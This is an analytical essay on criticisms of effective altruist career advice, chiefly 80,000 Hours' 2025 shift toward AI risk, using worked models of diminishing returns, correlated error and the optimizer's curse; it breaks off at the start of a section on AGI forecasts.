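# Objections to concentrating effective altruist career advice on AI risk

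## What the career advice says and what its critics object to

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on it. They sort the problems a person could work on into cause areas, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, biosecurity (preventing natural or engineered pandemics) and AI risk. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it or uses it to seize power, or it entrenches bad values for a very long time.

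Some effective altruists give money to the causes they favour, while others change jobs, and a few organisations specialise in advising them on which jobs to consider. The best known is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its researchers compare problems by how large they are, how few people already work on them, and how much progress further work would bring. 80,000 Hours estimates that extra work on the most pressing problems can be worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as extra work on familiar causes like education in rich countries. The most pressing problems, in this sense, are those where an additional person would do the most good, given who already works on them, and they are not necessarily the problems that do the most harm.

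80,000 Hours (2026) says it reaches people through a website, a book, a podcast, long videos, a job board, one-to-one conversations with an adviser, and headhunting, in which staff suggest candidates to employers. According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, the organisation had 50 staff, 12 of them in career services. Its four advisers aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first three months of 2026, so most readers will never speak to one. The job board has a wider reach. The organisation surveyed 91 employers and traced around 181 new placements to the board. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. What the organisation chooses to list or write about can therefore affect who applies for which jobs across much of the movement.

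### How AI came to the top of the list

Co-founder Benjamin Todd writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026) that the organisation began with global health, where a year at a charity such as the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. It moved on to factory farming, where the suffering seemed even greater and very little money was spent on reducing it. It then adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are among the most important reasons for action, and became concerned about disasters that could end civilisation. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and settled on AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

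It has ranked AI risk first ever since. For nine years, though, it also published a good deal of other material, and as late as 2024 only about a third of the episodes on its main podcast feed were about AI.

### The 2025 shift and its limits

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours posted *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The organisation committed to putting its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the staff had come to think it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They would do "little to no investigation" of careers in causes unrelated to AI, and expected to publish no new articles on those causes for the foreseeable future. They would also spend less time on building the EA community in general.

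The announcement set limits that some of the angrier reactions overlooked. Existing articles and episodes would stay online, though perhaps less prominently. The job board would still list jobs outside AI but hold them to a higher standard. The organisation also repeated that it did not think everyone trying to do the most good with their career should work on AI.

The new focus also covered jobs without "AI" in the title. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, so biosecurity stayed in scope wherever AI makes biological weapons easier to build. In the forum discussion, 80,000 Hours staff explained that the job board would treat nuclear security, and even some work on the EA movement itself, as relevant for the same reason. Staff would mostly cut the effort they put into finding jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate.

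The organisation acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected and described the decision as a bet that might fail. It also named other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, that advise on some of the areas it was leaving.

80,000 Hours set its detailed goals for 2025 only and promised to revisit them, but its focus on AI has held through 2026 and the wording has become firmer. Its strategy of May 2026 ranks the gravest dangers from advanced AI ahead of all other problems "by a considerable margin". These dangers are AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power in human hands, and biological risks that AI makes worse. The organisation still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that its priorities and activities would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

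The list of problems has also shifted toward AI. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled seizures of power near the top. Factory farming, global health and climate change remain among the "core problems" in the site menu that accompanied *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* (September 2026). But 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI are unlikely to stay current, because they will rest mainly on past research.

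Some newer advice is aimed at people who will never change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (25 November 2026), Rob Wiblin called a full-time switch to AI "fantastic", accepted that most people cannot make one, and proposed seven projects for those who don't switch.

### A complaint from 2019

The objection predates the 2025 announcement by more than five years. In November 2019, EA Forum users were arguing over *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* (2019), a post by a pseudonymous member, EarlyVelcro, who thought the organisation's main advice article recommended only one thing. EarlyVelcro doubted that advanced AI would arrive within several decades, and noted that some leading safety researchers expected it to be safe by default. EarlyVelcro also argued that 99.9 per cent of the population could not do productive safety research, which made the advice almost useless to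 nearly everyone reading it. Even if the field deserved funding, EarlyVelcro questioned whether the leading organisations should put it above every other cause.

Todd replied that only two of the nine career paths the article prioritised were directly about AI safety. A colleague, Howie, added that the movement's focus should be nowhere near that narrow. He conceded that the page could give the wrong impression, and expected AI to make up a smaller share of the organisation's content over the next few years. Another reader thought the two-in-nine figure somewhat understated the focus on AI, since several of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly. One of the researchers EarlyVelcro had cited as an optimist commented that a 90 per cent chance of safety leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is worth reducing.

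The doubt about timing has held up least well. Todd reports that since 2020 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has fallen from 50 years away to five. That change does not address the worries about who can do the work or about one cause taking priority over all others. Howie's reassurance has also not lasted, because the 2025 strategy took the organisation in the opposite direction.

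### Three claims that critics run together

EarlyVelcro's post moved quickly between three propositions, and much of the later argument has done the same. It helps to give them names.

- The ranking claim: AI risk is the most pressing problem, so that one more person does the most good there.
- The career claim: a typical reader of the advice should go and work on it.
- The promotion claim: the main advisory bodies should promote little else.

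80,000 Hours accepts the ranking claim but is "pretty sure" that its exact ordering of problems is wrong somewhere. Its position on the career claim is weaker than critics tend to assume. It aims for most people who engage with its advice to try to work on one of the top problems on its list, which includes problems other than AI. It gives three reasons why they should not all choose the same one. First, people differ in personal fit, or how productive they would be in a given role. Second, each additional person working on a crowded problem adds less than the one before. Third, somebody has to explore the less familiar problems so that others can follow if they turn out to be promising.

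Someone can do more good outside the top-ranked problem even if the ranking is right. Suppose an average worker does ten times as much good on AI risk as on farmed animal welfare, but a particular campaigner would be thirty times as productive in an animal welfare job as in any AI job she could get. She would do three times as much good by staying in animal welfare. These figures are invented, but the organisation thinks a better-fitting opportunity may bring 100 times the impact, so a factor of thirty is well within the range it allows for.

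One commenter on the 2025 announcement thought AI safety was probably a good idea and expected to be decent at it, but had decided against it because the work "would totally fry my nerves". A staff member replied that this was one reason the organisation does not recommend the work to everyone.

Someone can also accept the ranking claim and reject the promotion claim. The sharpest early criticism of the shift came from zdgroff, a forum user who works on AI full time, is mostly persuaded of a strong form of longtermism, and agreed during the exchange that AI risk was the best guess for the top problem. zdgroff argued that central organisations still should not focus entirely on AI risk, because the top cause was uncertain and a broad community was valuable.

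Another commenter, Romain, had found the movement through 80,000 Hours while looking for general advice on doing good. He was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers, yet he now gives the largest part of his donations to AI. If many people are like him, an adviser who accepts the ranking claim and wants as many recruits to AI safety as possible could still do better by showing newcomers several causes. Staff replied that the narrower focus might shrink the audience. They thought this worth accepting because careers vary so much in impact, and because hiding their alarm about AI would misinform the website's users.

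The organisation accepts the promotion claim almost entirely for its own work, but does not extend it to everyone else's. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, wrote in the same discussion that he did not expect the whole EA community to take the same approach. Critics answer that this matters less than it sounds because the other advisers are much smaller, so when the largest one narrows its focus, much of the advice that people come across narrows too.

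### The objections and their targets

Several of the main objections apply to more than one claim, and the most popular ones don't apply to the ranking claim.

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| AGI may come later, or prove less dangerous, than the advisers think, which would make one more worker now worth less than they suppose. | Ranking |
| AI comes out on top only if one accepts disputed moral views, and it is unwise to stake everything on those. | Ranking, promotion |
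| AI will not make work on other problems as pointless as its advocates suggest. | Ranking |
| Work meant to reduce the risk may speed up the technology, or lend respectability to the companies building it. | Ranking, career |
| Status and social pressure draw in people whose skills or temperament suit other work. | Career |
| People have different strengths, so a group does more good by spreading out than by competing for the same posts. | Career |
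| A community that relies on a single judgement will all be wrong together if that judgement is wrong. | Promotion |
| People who share a cause, a reading list and a set of funders stop catching one another's mistakes. | Promotion |
| Other causes lose recruits and attention when the best-known adviser stops looking into them. | Promotion |

The objection about harm is in the ranking row because of how the organisation defines "pressing". Under that definition, even a danger as grave as people fear may not be the most pressing problem if the next person to work on it is as likely to make things worse as better.

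Some of the criticism is about manner and would stand even if all three claims were true. Critics outside the movement can be blunt. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) records accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Critics inside the movement more often sound hurt. In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community* (March 2025), a newcomer called the shift potentially justified but was wary of how little transparency and outside input had gone into it. Nick Laing, another forum member, objected that the announcement barely acknowledged what the shift would mean for people committed to global health and animal welfare. Staff conceded that they should have done more to show they had weighed those consequences.

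## Why advisers favour AI: urgency and the value of one more worker

80,000 Hours bases its case for putting AI first on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, how few people are trying to prevent one, how long they have, and how widely the good a person can do varies between causes. Anyone who wants to overturn the ranking has to refute one of these premises or show that the ranking does not follow from them.

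### The premises

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the fullest account of what is at stake. It starts from the premise that progress has always depended on people to produce and apply new ideas. If AI systems could do that work, companies could run thousands of copies, possibly hundreds of millions, and use some to design better AI. Some researchers think a century of progress might then happen in a decade. 80,000 Hours fears that such rapid progress would make the dangers at the top of its list more likely and harder to deal with.

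The organisation accepts that shortages of computing power, energy or data might slow this process down, and that some work may prove very hard to automate. It thinks preparation is worthwhile even if the chance of a rapid transformation is only 10 per cent. But it concedes that the uncertainty makes it harder to compare AI with problems like factory farming, and those comparisons matter most to critics inside the movement.

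Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. As 80,000 Hours reports, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. 80,000 Hours suspects that both groups would give higher estimates today. Still, other things being equal, a reader who trusts the superforecasters will think the problem about an eighth as large as a reader who trusts the specialists will.

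A large risk is no reason to change careers if nobody can reduce it. The 80,000 Hours article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) reports that 70 per cent of respondents to Grace's survey wanted safety research to get more priority. Most respondents also thought that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was harder than other problems in AI. Some people think only halting AI development would work. Fenwick and Qureshi are more hopeful, and list things people can already work on, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out, safety standards and liability law.

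80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI, while the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. It does not expect the market to fill this gap, because AI companies face pressure to build quickly and would bear only part of the harm they risk causing.

When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, it argued that people had a window to influence AGI before laws and norms settled. Fenwick and Qureshi think the window for developing effective safeguards may also be narrow.

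The last premise is that causes differ enormously in how much good an extra person can do. The organisation's figure of 100 to 1,000 times applies to moving out of a familiar cause. It shows why someone might leave teaching for AI safety, but not that AI is far ahead of biosecurity or farmed animal welfare, which effective altruists had already picked out as unusually promising.

### What one more worker adds

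Newcomers to a crowded field add less because earlier arrivals tend to have taken the most promising work. This effect is usually called diminishing returns, and a simple formula makes its size easier to see.

Suppose a field does the same amount of extra good every time its workforce doubles, so that going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The total then grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, n:

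total good = w × ln(n)

Here w is the importance of the cause. It covers both the size of the problem and how readily it yields to effort. The slope of the curve is the marginal value, meaning the extra good from one more worker given those already there:

marginal value = w / n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has an importance of 10 and 3,000 workers, while another cause has an importance of 1 and 500 workers. The next person would add 10/3,000, or 1/300, in AI and 1/500 in the other cause, so they would add two-thirds more in AI. That gap is much smaller than the tenfold difference in importance because AI already has six times as many workers.

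New recruits should keep choosing AI until its workforce reaches 5,000, at which point the next person adds 1/500 in either field. After that, ten people should go to AI for every one who goes to the other cause. The same ratio gives the best split of a fixed workforce, about 91 per cent in AI and 9 per cent in the other cause.

Moving too many people into AI can do a lot of damage. If the best split of 5,500 people is 5,000 in AI and 500 in another cause, moving 400 of the 500 into AI gives AI 8 per cent more staff but leaves the other cause with 80 per cent fewer. The damage is about the same as if 400 people, drawn from both causes in proportion to their size, had stopped working.

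These results depend on the shape of the curve, and the logarithm is only a convenient guess. If returns fall off more slowly, so that marginal value is w divided by the square root of n, the best split is 99 to 1. If they fall off faster, so that marginal value is w divided by n squared, the best split is about 76 to 24. The logarithm also makes an empty field infinitely bad. Replacing n with n + 1 removes this problem, and sending everybody to AI is then best only for a workforce of nine or fewer.

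A closer deadline can raise the value of an extra year of work. Suppose that what matters is the total work done before the deadline. A field of 3,000 people will do 90,000 years of work if it has 30 years left, but only 30,000 if it has ten. An extra year of work is then worth three times as much under the shorter deadline, provided the stakes stay the same and the returns to total work still follow the logarithmic curve.

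For a newcomer who has to retrain, though, a shorter deadline can make the move less worthwhile. Someone who needs three years of training can then work for seven years in a ten-year window, but only two in a five-year one. Each of those two years counts double, but the person's total contribution still falls by more than 40 per cent. Urgency is therefore a stronger reason to work on AI for people who can start soon than for a student choosing a first degree, and anyone who does so can still move to another cause once the window has closed.

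### How far growth has moved the margin

On this formula, the size of the workforce matters as much as the importance of the cause, so an out-of-date headcount can make the ranking wrong. The best public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which lists AI safety organisations and estimates how many staff each one had. It estimates a total of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in fields such as policy and advocacy, up from about 400 in 2022.

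That is growth of around 40 per cent a year. The technical side has grown at a steadier 21 per cent over the longer run, but the new count still found 620 workers, more than the 484 that McAleese's earlier model had predicted for 2025.

If returns are logarithmic, going from 400 workers to 1,100 cuts the value of one more worker to 36 per cent of what it was, unless the work has become more important. It would have to be 2.75 times as important for the case to be as strong as it was in 2022. 80,000 Hours could reasonably argue that it is, since the organisation now expects AGI much sooner than most of its staff once did. But then the case rests more on urgency and less on neglect.

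The number of workers is less certain than its growth. One academic who works on technical safety commented that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and had missed many who do the same work under another label. Another commenter said McAleese had overcounted by crediting the commenter's own research centre with 25 workers, when perhaps a quarter of its activity was relevant. Most of the criticism was that the total was too low. Todd is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger of AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. He adds that many of the other key risks get less attention.

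80,000 Hours counted 300 people in 2022 and now estimates a few thousand. Part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of work, so the two figures don't show tenfold growth.

If McAleese's total has kept growing by 21 to 40 per cent a year, it would have reached between 1,300 and 1,550 in September 2026. In the worked example, AI starts with 3,000 workers and loses its advantage at 5,000. At those growth rates, it would reach 5,000 in one and a half to three years if the other cause did not change. A student who takes the advice today could therefore finish training after the advantage has gone.

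McAleese counted people, not money, which can be the tighter limit because it determines how many jobs there are. If an organisation can afford only one job and has two good candidates, a newcomer who gets it displaces the other candidate, and the field doesn't grow. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 people about this at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in the EA movement.

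On average, they thought that getting their first choice instead of their second was worth $88,737 to their organisation for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. Filling the post at all was worth $272,222 and $1,450,000. A newcomer who narrowly beats the runner-up therefore adds about a third of what the post is worth, plus whatever the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere. These figures are rough, because several respondents found the questions too difficult and the answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000. Hiring in AI safety may also look different, since the forum focused on EA's branding and funding. Even so, w/n is the value of an extra worker, and an extra applicant for an existing post may add much less.

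### Is reducing the risk worth as much as it seems?

The worked example used an invented value of 10 for importance, and the most serious objection to the ranking concerns the real value. Many longtermists think preventing human extinction has astronomical value, because so many people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts their ethics, including the view that future wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, but disputes how they calculate that value.

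Thorstad starts with a model in which each century of human life is worth v and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, while at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose people alive today cut this century's risk by some fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything humanity can expect afterwards. Multiplying the two gives the value of the reduction, and the r cancels out:

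f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and removing it is worth a century, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. People who think the risk is very high see more of it to prevent, but their view also implies that preventing it saves less, because humanity will probably not survive the centuries that follow.

Thorstad tests several assumptions that might support the astronomical figure. Even if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. If every century had the same value and people could somehow make that cut permanent, it would be worth five-ninths of a century.

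The assumption that does work is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent a century for as long as the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
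|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put a great deal of effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to make the remaining time as happy as possible.

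Thorstad doubts that the drop in risk is coming. The usual reason for thinking risk is high is that people have invented dangerous technologies, and they will presumably invent more. He considers whether humanity might become wiser or more united, but thinks the gains would be much too small to support the argument. Even uniting the larger countries might only make them care up to twenty times more about extinction, because each would be acting for the whole world's population instead of just its own.

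Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often assume far too many future people. The philosopher William MacAskill has pictured a future of five million groups of ten billion people each. Projections in which birth rates stay below replacement leave only two or three such groups still to be born.

### What the critique misses about AI

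Thorstad himself points out an obvious gap in this argument. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because the question is too large for one paper. That is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but the gap matters a great deal for an adviser who ranks AI first, since advanced AI is among the more plausible ways the danger could end. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* page lists reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman for expecting risk to fall. For instance, aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

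The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts nuclear war, a danger that recurs every year for as long as the weapons exist, with the arrival of superintelligent AI, which may be a single event after which most of the danger is over. If so, a model that assumes the same risk in every century would exaggerate the long-run chance of extinction. The post suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, secures humanity's survival. When a commenter asked why 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

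Even a modest probability makes a big difference to the expected value. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the most favourable figure in the table is correct, and a one-tenth cut in risk is otherwise worth a tenth of a century, the expected value is about eight centuries, some eighty times the pessimistic figure. At 0.5 per cent it is still 0.9 of a century. Thorstad has shown that a high risk today does not by itself make risk reduction astronomically valuable, but not that someone who is unsure about the long run should use his low figures. However, this reply is supported only by a guess about probabilities, and it makes much of the value depend on what AI will do after people have made it safe.

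The low figures are also less damaging than they look. In his second paper, Thorstad considers a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1 per cent this century. If total existential risk is 20 per cent, the programme costs at least $250 for each year of life it saves, while the best global health charities can save one for about $100. That poor result comes partly from the programme's assumed price and effect.

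The same model can produce a very different result for AI. Ten billion people living through a century make a trillion years of life. If one person's work for a year removes a billionth of this century's total risk, it is worth 1,000 years of life, which would cost about $100,000 to buy through global health charities. A field of 3,000 people would need to remove 0.003 per cent of the risk over ten years to match that rate. Nobody knows whether it does, and some of the work could add to the risk. Still, AI safety can compete with global health if its workers make a small but real difference, even without assuming an astronomically valuable future.

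Thorstad's criticism matters more when the causes are already close. In the worked example, AI's importance only has to fall from 10 to 6 for the next worker to do equal good in either field. If the true starting figure were 1,000, a cut of that size would hardly matter. His models also cover only extinction, while 80,000 Hours worries about lasting seizures of power too. Thorstad doubts, however, that including such outcomes would make reducing the risk more important.

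### From the next worker to a whole community

If the premises hold, someone who would be about equally good in either field and could start soon should fairly clearly lean towards AI. The premises are much less useful for deciding how many people a movement should want in each field, because that depends on the relative importance of the causes as well as on where one more worker would do more good today.

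The leaders who answered the Rethink Priorities survey wanted a much more even split than 91 to 9. On average they would have given 26.8 per cent of the movement's money to AI safety, 15.7 per cent to global health and 14.7 per cent to farmed animal welfare, with the rest spread over many other causes. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent.

Under the logarithmic formula, the best share for each cause is its share of total importance. If the respondents reasoned this way, they saw AI as less than twice as important as global health or farmed animals. They may instead have been hedging between moral views, and they answered before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. They also leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas.

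Advisers face a further difficulty because many people act on the same advice at once. Suppose 4,000 new recruits arrive in the worked example and all of them go into AI, giving it 7,000 workers while the other cause stays at 500. About 180 of the recruits should have gone to the other cause. The resulting loss is roughly equivalent to losing 30 workers, which is small compared with the good the other recruits do. The loss from moving 400 people out of the smaller cause was more than ten times as large, although the community was smaller.

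So a community can send many newcomers to AI and lose little, as long as the other causes keep the people they have. 80,000 Hours expects the causes it has moved away from to become more neglected. If they do, by its own reasoning the next person to enter one of them will be more valuable.

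## What happens if a whole community is wrong together

The worked example above treated AI's importance as a known value of 10. Advisers actually have to estimate that number, and everyone who follows their advice relies on the same estimate. If it is too high, they will all be wrong in the same direction, which is called correlated error. A simple model shows that correlated error alone is not enough reason to spread people over several causes, though critics often argue that it is.

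### A thousand people and one bet

Suppose 1,000 people each take a career bet with a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing none. Each does 6 units on average, so the expected total is 6,000 units, whether their outcomes are independent or they all succeed or fail together.

The spread of the total is very different, though. One person's result has a variance of 10² × 0.6 × 0.4, or 24. If the results are independent, the variances add up to 24,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically lands from its average, is the square root of that, about 155, so the group will nearly always do between 5,500 and 6,500 units of good. If the results are identical, the total is either 10,000 or nothing, and the standard deviation is about 4,900.

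Real careers fall somewhere in between. A job may suit someone badly or a project may collapse without affecting the rest of the group. But if AI turns out to be harmless, everyone's work on making it safe loses its point at once. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the shared judgement about AI is right and that, if it is, each person has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Each person still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the group now has a one-in-four chance of achieving nothing, and the standard deviation is about 3,470.

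A risk-neutral adviser, who cares only about the average outcome, has no reason to mind any of this, and will recommend AI to all 1,000 people in every version of the model if the alternative is a safe job worth 5 units. Correlation doesn't change one person's prospects either, because the chance of a wasted career is 40 per cent however many others waste theirs. Correlation can even help if averting a catastrophe takes 8,000 units of work, because 1,000 independent workers will practically never manage that, while a group that succeeds or fails together will manage it 60 per cent of the time.

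Effective altruists are a tiny part of the world's workforce, so even if nearly all of them worked on AI, humanity's efforts could still be better balanced than before. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, while the people who worry most about AI may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

### When correlation does matter

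The diminishing returns described in the last section do not change the risk-neutral answer. Suppose AI has a 60 per cent chance of having an importance of 16.7 and a 40 per cent chance of having none. The average is still 10, so under the logarithmic formula the best split of the workforce is 91 to 9, the same as if an importance of 10 were certain.

Correlation reduces the value of the community's work if successes overlap, so that the thousandth adds less than the first. For example, several research teams might all fix the same flaw. If the value of the work grows with the square root of the total, the all-or-nothing bet is worth only as much as a guaranteed 3,600 units, while the independent bets are still worth almost 6,000. An altruist who thinks the last life saved matters as much as the first will accept this adjustment for duplicated work, but not for the amount of good done.

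Some people also care a great deal about achieving at least something. Suppose there is a second cause in which each worker has a 50 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good, and whose success doesn't depend on what happens in AI. Moving 100 of the 1,000 people there lowers the expected total from 6,000 to 5,900. In the all-or-nothing version, it also halves the chance that the whole group achieves nothing, from 40 to 20 per cent. The loss is small, but if the AI work fails, the group can still do at most 1,000 units of good. Moving 500 people raises that maximum to 5,000 but lowers the expected total to 5,500.

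Learning is a better argument for diversifying if the adviser doesn't mind risk. A thousand people making the same bet learn only whether one idea was right. Suppose 50 of them spend a few years on a less familiar cause that has a one-in-three chance of being worth 15 units per person and is otherwise worth nothing. Compared with staying on the shared bet, this loses 50 units on average. If the cause turns out well, 100 other people can move into it and gain 9 units each, or 900 in total. Given the one-in-three chance of success, the expected gain is 300 units. Exploring is therefore worthwhile if the chance that enough time will remain to use the result is better than one in six. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in three years may doubt that the chance is that high.

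Skills raise a similar problem. If the judgement about AI is wrong and all 1,000 people can move to jobs where they do 5 units of good each, the community still achieves 5,000. If the other fields have lost their teachers and managers, and each newcomer can do only 1 unit, it achieves 1,000. With a 40 per cent chance that the judgement is wrong, the expected loss from this difference is 1,600 units, more than a quarter of the value of the original bet. The loss is less likely when a few people fail separately, because they can join teams that others have kept going, and those teams may not exist if a thousand people fail together.

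Some 80,000 Hours staff recognised this danger. Chana Messinger, who was new to the organisation and excited by the shift, told critics in 2025 that it could still be a long-term mistake if it damaged the community's intellectual life, a case of "eating the seed corn". In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said a big advantage of building a community around doing good in general is that it can switch causes. He also said the case for working directly on AI had grown stronger as forecast timelines shortened.

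### Is the 60 per cent too high?

The model's results so far depend on the odds being correct. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the expected total is 5,000, and even a risk-neutral adviser has made a mistake. If a thousand people judged the odds separately, their errors would partly cancel out, but not if they all relied on the same estimate.

There is also reason to expect that error to be an overestimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when none of the estimates is biased. An option is more likely to come first if chance has pushed its estimate up.

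The forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces a small example. Three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so people who choose the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

The same arithmetic could produce the 60 per cent in the career model. Suppose an adviser compares three causes, each with a true 50 per cent chance of success, and the adviser's estimates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. On average, the best-looking cause will appear to have a 60 per cent chance. If the adviser compares ten such causes, that figure rises to about 68 per cent.

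Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. In its simplest form, the adviser pulls each estimate towards the value of a typical option, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted value = typical value + k × (estimate − typical value)

Here k is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the error. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the adjustment shrinks the gaps between causes but doesn't change their order.

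If some estimates are much less reliable than others, the adjustment can change how causes rank. Suppose a typical cause is worth 2 and true values have a standard deviation of 3. AI scores 10 with an error of 6, while another cause scores 7 with an error of 1.5. For AI, k is 0.2 and the adjusted value is 3.6. For the other cause, k is 0.8 and the adjusted value is 6, so it moves ahead of AI.

This version should worry people who compare very different causes. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) warned that the overstatement grows rapidly with uncertainty, and that effective altruists are often very unsure about the causes they favour. A commenter in its forum discussion pointed out that the value of AI safety research is much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

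How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how far ahead AI really is. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true gap between options grows. If AI is ten times as important as competing causes, it would probably have come first without any luck, but if it is only slightly ahead, luck may explain the whole lead. The curse gives advisers a reason to mark AI down, but they can't work out by how much without some independent idea of what a typical cause is worth and how large their errors are.

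### Four ways to be wrong about AI

Advisers who put AI first rely on four beliefs: that powerful AI will come fairly soon, that it will be dangerous by default, that extra people can reduce the danger, and that certain dangers need those people. If each belief has an independent 88 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 60 per cent.

Dangerous AI may arrive later than expected. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues for treating AI as a "normal technology" unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. If he is right, someone who trained for an emergency in 2029 could spend much of their career waiting for it. Ord adds that the technology may change in the meantime, since large language models did not exist nine years ago. Expertise in today's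 systems could be out of date before dangerous ones exist.

Powerful AI may also arrive as soon as expected and be fairly easy to control. zdgroff, the early critic of the 2025 shift, accepted that timelines had shortened but thought it unclear whether the case for AI as an existential risk had strengthened. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it does not show that the systems will turn against people.

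A third possibility is that the danger is real but extra people can't do much about it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, takes the risk very seriously. But Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AI systems will work out a solution while improving themselves. If they do, some of today's research may prove unnecessary, though it could still help people decide whether to trust those systems.

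Finally, the community may be right about AI but train for the wrong part of the problem. Todd says people easily equate AI risk with alignment and so think only technical researchers can help. Addressing concentration of power requires people who understand politics and institutions, and protecting against engineered pandemics requires engineers and people who can build companies. Employers that 80,000 Hours surveyed often said their biggest shortage was in operations, such as management, hiring and finance.

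| If this goes wrong | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|
| AI arrives late | Some AI careers that pay off in ten years or more |
| AI is easy to control | People who stayed in other causes |
| Extra safety work achieves little | Efforts to slow AI down, and people in other causes |
| The community picked the wrong danger | A wider mix of skills and problems within AI |

Two of the four failures in the table call for variety within AI, so the correlation argument supports critics less than they might like. The defenders' usual answer is also incomplete, because however many different jobs 80,000 Hours finds in AI, they provide little insurance against AI being easy to control.

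### Where the forecasts stand

The best systematic evidence on timing comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

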